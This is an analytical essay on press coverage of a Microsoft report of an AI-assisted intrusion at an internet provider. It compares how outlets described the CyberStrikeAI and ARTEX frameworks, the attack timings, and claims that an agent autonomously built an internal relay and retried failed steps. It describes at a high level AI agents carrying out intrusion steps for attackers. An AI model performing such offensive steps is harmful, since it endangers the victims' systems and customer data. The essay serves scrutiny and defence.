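A weaker argument against automation is MalwareTech's claim in September that attacks automated with AI were still extremely rare, so nobody could know whether an automatic defence would beat one. The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, beginning that same month. But MalwareTech is right that very fast attacks are not new. In 2003, the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. No security team could have kept up, and the machines that escaped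 were mostly those the worm couldn't reach or infect.

A company like the provider would do best to start with measures that don't depend on anyone's reaction time, such as securing the upload folder, limiting the database's permissions and restricting outgoing traffic. Approval in advance comes next, because it takes little effort and saves the most time in many companies. Automatic disconnection is justified for a few alarms that are nearly always right, on servers the company can do without for half an hour. It makes most sense at night, when fewer customers would notice a mistake and there may be nobody awake to disconnect a server by hand.

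## How the security press told the story

Maniath and Jasmin gave their post a restrained title, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, which includes neither the name CyberStrikeAI nor the 13 minutes. The 13-minute figure comes from a sentence in the post that begins "The techniques were largely familiar, but the operation placed PHP shells" and goes on to the three peer servers. Several headline writers used the second half of that sentence but left out that the techniques were largely familiar.

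Microsoft estimates that its post takes 18 minutes to read. Many of the news accounts take two to four minutes, so they leave out most of the post.

### Decipher's new age

Dennis Fisher wrote the boldest headline, *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here*, for the security news site Decipher on 2 December. It doesn't say how long the attack took or mention an attacker, and it makes the attacks sound much more novel than Microsoft did. Fisher's opening sentence describes "a fundamental shift in pace and adaptability" in attackers' behaviour, whereas Microsoft found familiar techniques carried out quickly.

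The two views are compatible if only the pace has changed. Fisher's claim of an "age" is harder to assess because it is ambiguous. If it means that attackers now use these frameworks in real intrusions and that defenders should expect them, the evidence from the autumn supports it. By then, Microsoft had named six groups that used ARTEX, and Kaspersky had described CyberStrikeAI being used inside a victim's network.

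If it means that such intrusions are now the norm, the evidence is much weaker. Rapid7 found that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks. The share of all intrusions that involve a framework would settle the matter, but it can't be calculated from Microsoft's seven similar cases or the counts of exposed consoles.

Fisher also makes the evidence sound broader than it is by describing Microsoft's work as an analysis of "recent intrusions" aimed at internet providers. Only one of the eight victims was an internet provider, although another sold telecommunications and payment services.

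### ARTEX and the FBI alert

Decipher pairs CyberStrikeAI with ARTEX throughout and calls both "part of an evolution in offensive tooling". Pairing them makes sense as a description of the software, since they have similar designs and the same stated purpose.

It is less accurate as a description of the break-in. Fisher writes that Microsoft's analysis shows how frameworks "such as CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX" are changing the speed of attacks. But the attackers installed ARTEX after the break-in, so the seven and 13 minutes are not evidence of ARTEX's speed.

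The FBI alert has the same limitation. Fisher quotes its finding that cheap DeepSeek models dominated attackers' ARTEX installations. That finding is about other people's servers and a different framework, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek helped with the break-in at the internet provider. A reader who meets it in an article about that break-in could easily conclude that DeepSeek did help.

Fisher also writes that the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub "soon after adversaries began abusing it". The FBI dates the first abuse to August, and the code disappeared on 8 October, five to ten weeks later. That may be quick for a volunteer who first had to learn of the attacks, but it was at least half of the time that the original had been public.

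Even so, the alert is a useful addition because it shows that an American agency was worried about this type of software before Microsoft published the case, and because it gives readers a source that doesn't sell security products.

### One word about the relay

The most important difference between Decipher's account and Microsoft's is the word "autonomously". Microsoft described the operation "building an internal relay within minutes when direct outbound connections failed", while Fisher wrote in Decipher that "the operation autonomously configured a peer server as an internal relay".

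Microsoft's evidence does not show whether an agent or a person decided to build the relay, and "within minutes" leaves enough time for either.

Fisher may have meant only that the attackers improvised the relay during the intrusion, but the article's description of the platform suggests a stronger meaning. A few paragraphs earlier, Fisher explains that CyberStrikeAI's agents can correct a failed step and retry "without operator intervention". When the article describes the relay, it turns this claim about what the software can do into one about what happened at the provider.

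Microsoft's wording makes this slip easier. Its analysts write that "the operation" inspected a server, recovered credentials and uploaded web shells. The term is sensible when nobody knows whether a person or an agent acted, because it covers both. But readers already thinking about AI agents can take it to mean the software. Fisher does this explicitly when describing the database probe, writing that "the agent" moved the packet offset from 26 to 28 bytes.

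Fisher adds that the relay ensured "continued C2 connectivity" (C2 means command and control). But Faisal reports that Microsoft could not confirm one continuous command-and-control session. The relay presumably restored some contact with the attackers' server, but it is unknown how steady that contact was.

Fisher does qualify the article's account, concluding that the operation "may be guided by a human" while the individual steps run at machine speed. This is much closer to Microsoft's position, but it allows only for a person who set the goals, while Microsoft's evidence leaves open the possibility that a person also chose the steps.

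### The other headlines

Other outlets worded their headlines more cautiously. *Microsoft Links Linux Intrusion at Internet Provider to AI-Assisted Activity* (Cerrudo, 2026), published by eSecurity Planet, a site for people who buy and run security products, does not mention timing. Neither does the most literal headline, *Microsoft links ISP intrusion to CyberStrikeAI console* (Daws, 2026), from Telecoms Tech News. The security site Hackread ran a similar one, *Microsoft Links Linux Attack at Internet Provider to CyberStrikeAI* (Waqas, 2026).

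The table compares these headlines with Microsoft's title and five others.

| Headline | Clock | Role of AI | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maniath and Jasmin | None | Attackers use an AI-assisted framework | "Threat actors" |
| Decipher | None | AI frameworks define the intrusions | Not mentioned |
| The Hacker News | 13 minutes to three peer servers | The attack was AI-assisted | Not mentioned |
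| ThreatRoundup | Seven minutes to subscriber data | The intruders had AI assistance | "Intruders" |
| Cerrudo | None | A link to AI-assisted activity | Not mentioned |
| Daws | None | A link to a console | Not mentioned |
| Waqas | None | A link to CyberStrikeAI | Not mentioned |
| Faisal | 13 minutes for the whole breach | The tool carried out the breach | The tool takes the attacker's place |
| Fadda | 13 minutes for the whole breach | An "AI weapon" | Ties to the Chinese government |

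The Hacker News headline includes the end of Microsoft's 13-minute measurement, the three peer servers, but omits the start. That is reasonable in a headline, because readers still learn what took 13 minutes. Faisal and Fadda omit both the start and the end.

The body text also tends to omit the starting point, which is the first recovered command. Waqas writes that the attackers queried records "within seven minutes of the first command", without specifying that it was the first one recovered. Faisal initially counts from "first access", then gives the correct version a paragraph later. Writing "first known command" would have avoided the problem.

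**The role of AI.** Faisal's headline, *Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes*, is the furthest from the evidence. It describes a tool breaking into a company by itself and attributes that claim to Microsoft, which had cautioned against that conclusion. Faisal corrects this in the article, writing that attackers used the tool and that AI assisted only portions of the work.

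Daws errs slightly in the other direction. The headline is well supported, since the link to a console is the firmest part of Microsoft's case, but it leaves out the attackers' quick corrections after failures, which are the main reason to think that AI did some of the work. The Hacker News and ThreatRoundup used the term "AI-assisted", which is closest to what Microsoft concluded.

eSecurity Planet's restraint in December was not a fixed house style. In September it published an article about a different intrusion by Abdullahi (2026), *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*. That headline has both a clock and software in the role of the burglar. The summary beneath it is milder, with agents that "helped a threat actor" get in. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 had investigated that case and may have known more about what the agents did, so the stronger wording could have been better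 justified there.

In an otherwise careful story on 2 December, the news digest AIAIAI.FYI said there was "no evidence the attack was fully autonomous". That is a stronger claim than Microsoft's, which is that the evidence does not establish full autonomy. Some evidence, such as the quick repairs, fits an autonomous attack, but it fits a supervised one as well.

Most of the headlines describe what Microsoft did and don't mention the attackers. The omission matters little, since nobody knows who they are. Fadda's Italian headline brings in China instead, calling CyberStrikeAI "l'arma IA con legami col governo cinese", "the AI weapon with ties to the Chinese government".

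The developer reportedly has ties to China, but the headline applies those ties to the software, next to a sentence about a break-in. A reader could reasonably conclude that China had attacked an internet provider, although Microsoft has not attributed the attack to anyone.

None of the headlines mentions that the techniques were familiar, probably because familiar techniques are not news. The articles cover this better. The Hacker News and Faisal include the first half of Microsoft's sentence when they quote it. AIAIAI.FYI explains that AI made known techniques faster in this attack but created no new ones. One of Fadda's section titles begins "niente di nuovo" ("nothing new").

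Fadda exaggerates the speed instead. The article's summary calls the intrusion a record, although CrowdStrike had reported a 27-second breakout the year before. Fadda also writes that 13 minutes is the pace of an attack organized with an AI model's help, not that of an experienced state-backed group. The time alone can't show that, and an experienced group could also have been using AI.

Most of the headlines also omit the subscriber records, which matter more to the public than the web shells do. ThreatRoundup and 蕃新聞 in Taiwan mentioned the records in their headlines, so an internet provider's customers would learn that personal details were involved. Customers who saw the other headlines would learn only that someone had attacked servers.

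### What the outlets added

AIAIAI.FYI published its story less than nine hours after Microsoft's post and states that it checked the story against one source. Telecoms Tech News followed about three and a half hours later, and Decipher and eSecurity Planet published within 18 hours of the post. That was enough time to read the post closely but hardly enough to investigate a break-in at an unnamed company.

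No outlet is known to have obtained its own evidence about the intrusion or a comment from the provider. The outlets all took the figures of seven and 13 minutes from the same source, so their agreement does not further confirm them.

Several reports added useful background. The Hacker News drew on its own earlier reporting about ThreatBook's purchase and withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI. Faisal connected the case with the warning CISA had issued the day before. ThreatRoundup had the most advice for people who run servers, covering what to change and what to look for, and it told ordinary customers that there was no list of victims to check. Fadda, writing three days after Microsoft, covered the tool's history and the warnings from American agencies at greater length.

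Some of the background claims were stronger than the evidence supported. Faisal calls the case one of the clearest examples yet of AI speeding up a real attack, and ends by describing a speed advantage "measured in minutes, not days", although the size of the advantage is unknown. Kaspersky's case, a month earlier, was arguably a clearer example because it showed how the framework controlled a program on the victim's machine.

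A reporter with more time could have asked Microsoft the open questions, starting with when its analysts saw the console. Many countries require companies to notify a regulator or their customers after a leak of personal data, so a journalist in one of them might be able to identify the provider by matching such a notice to Microsoft's description.
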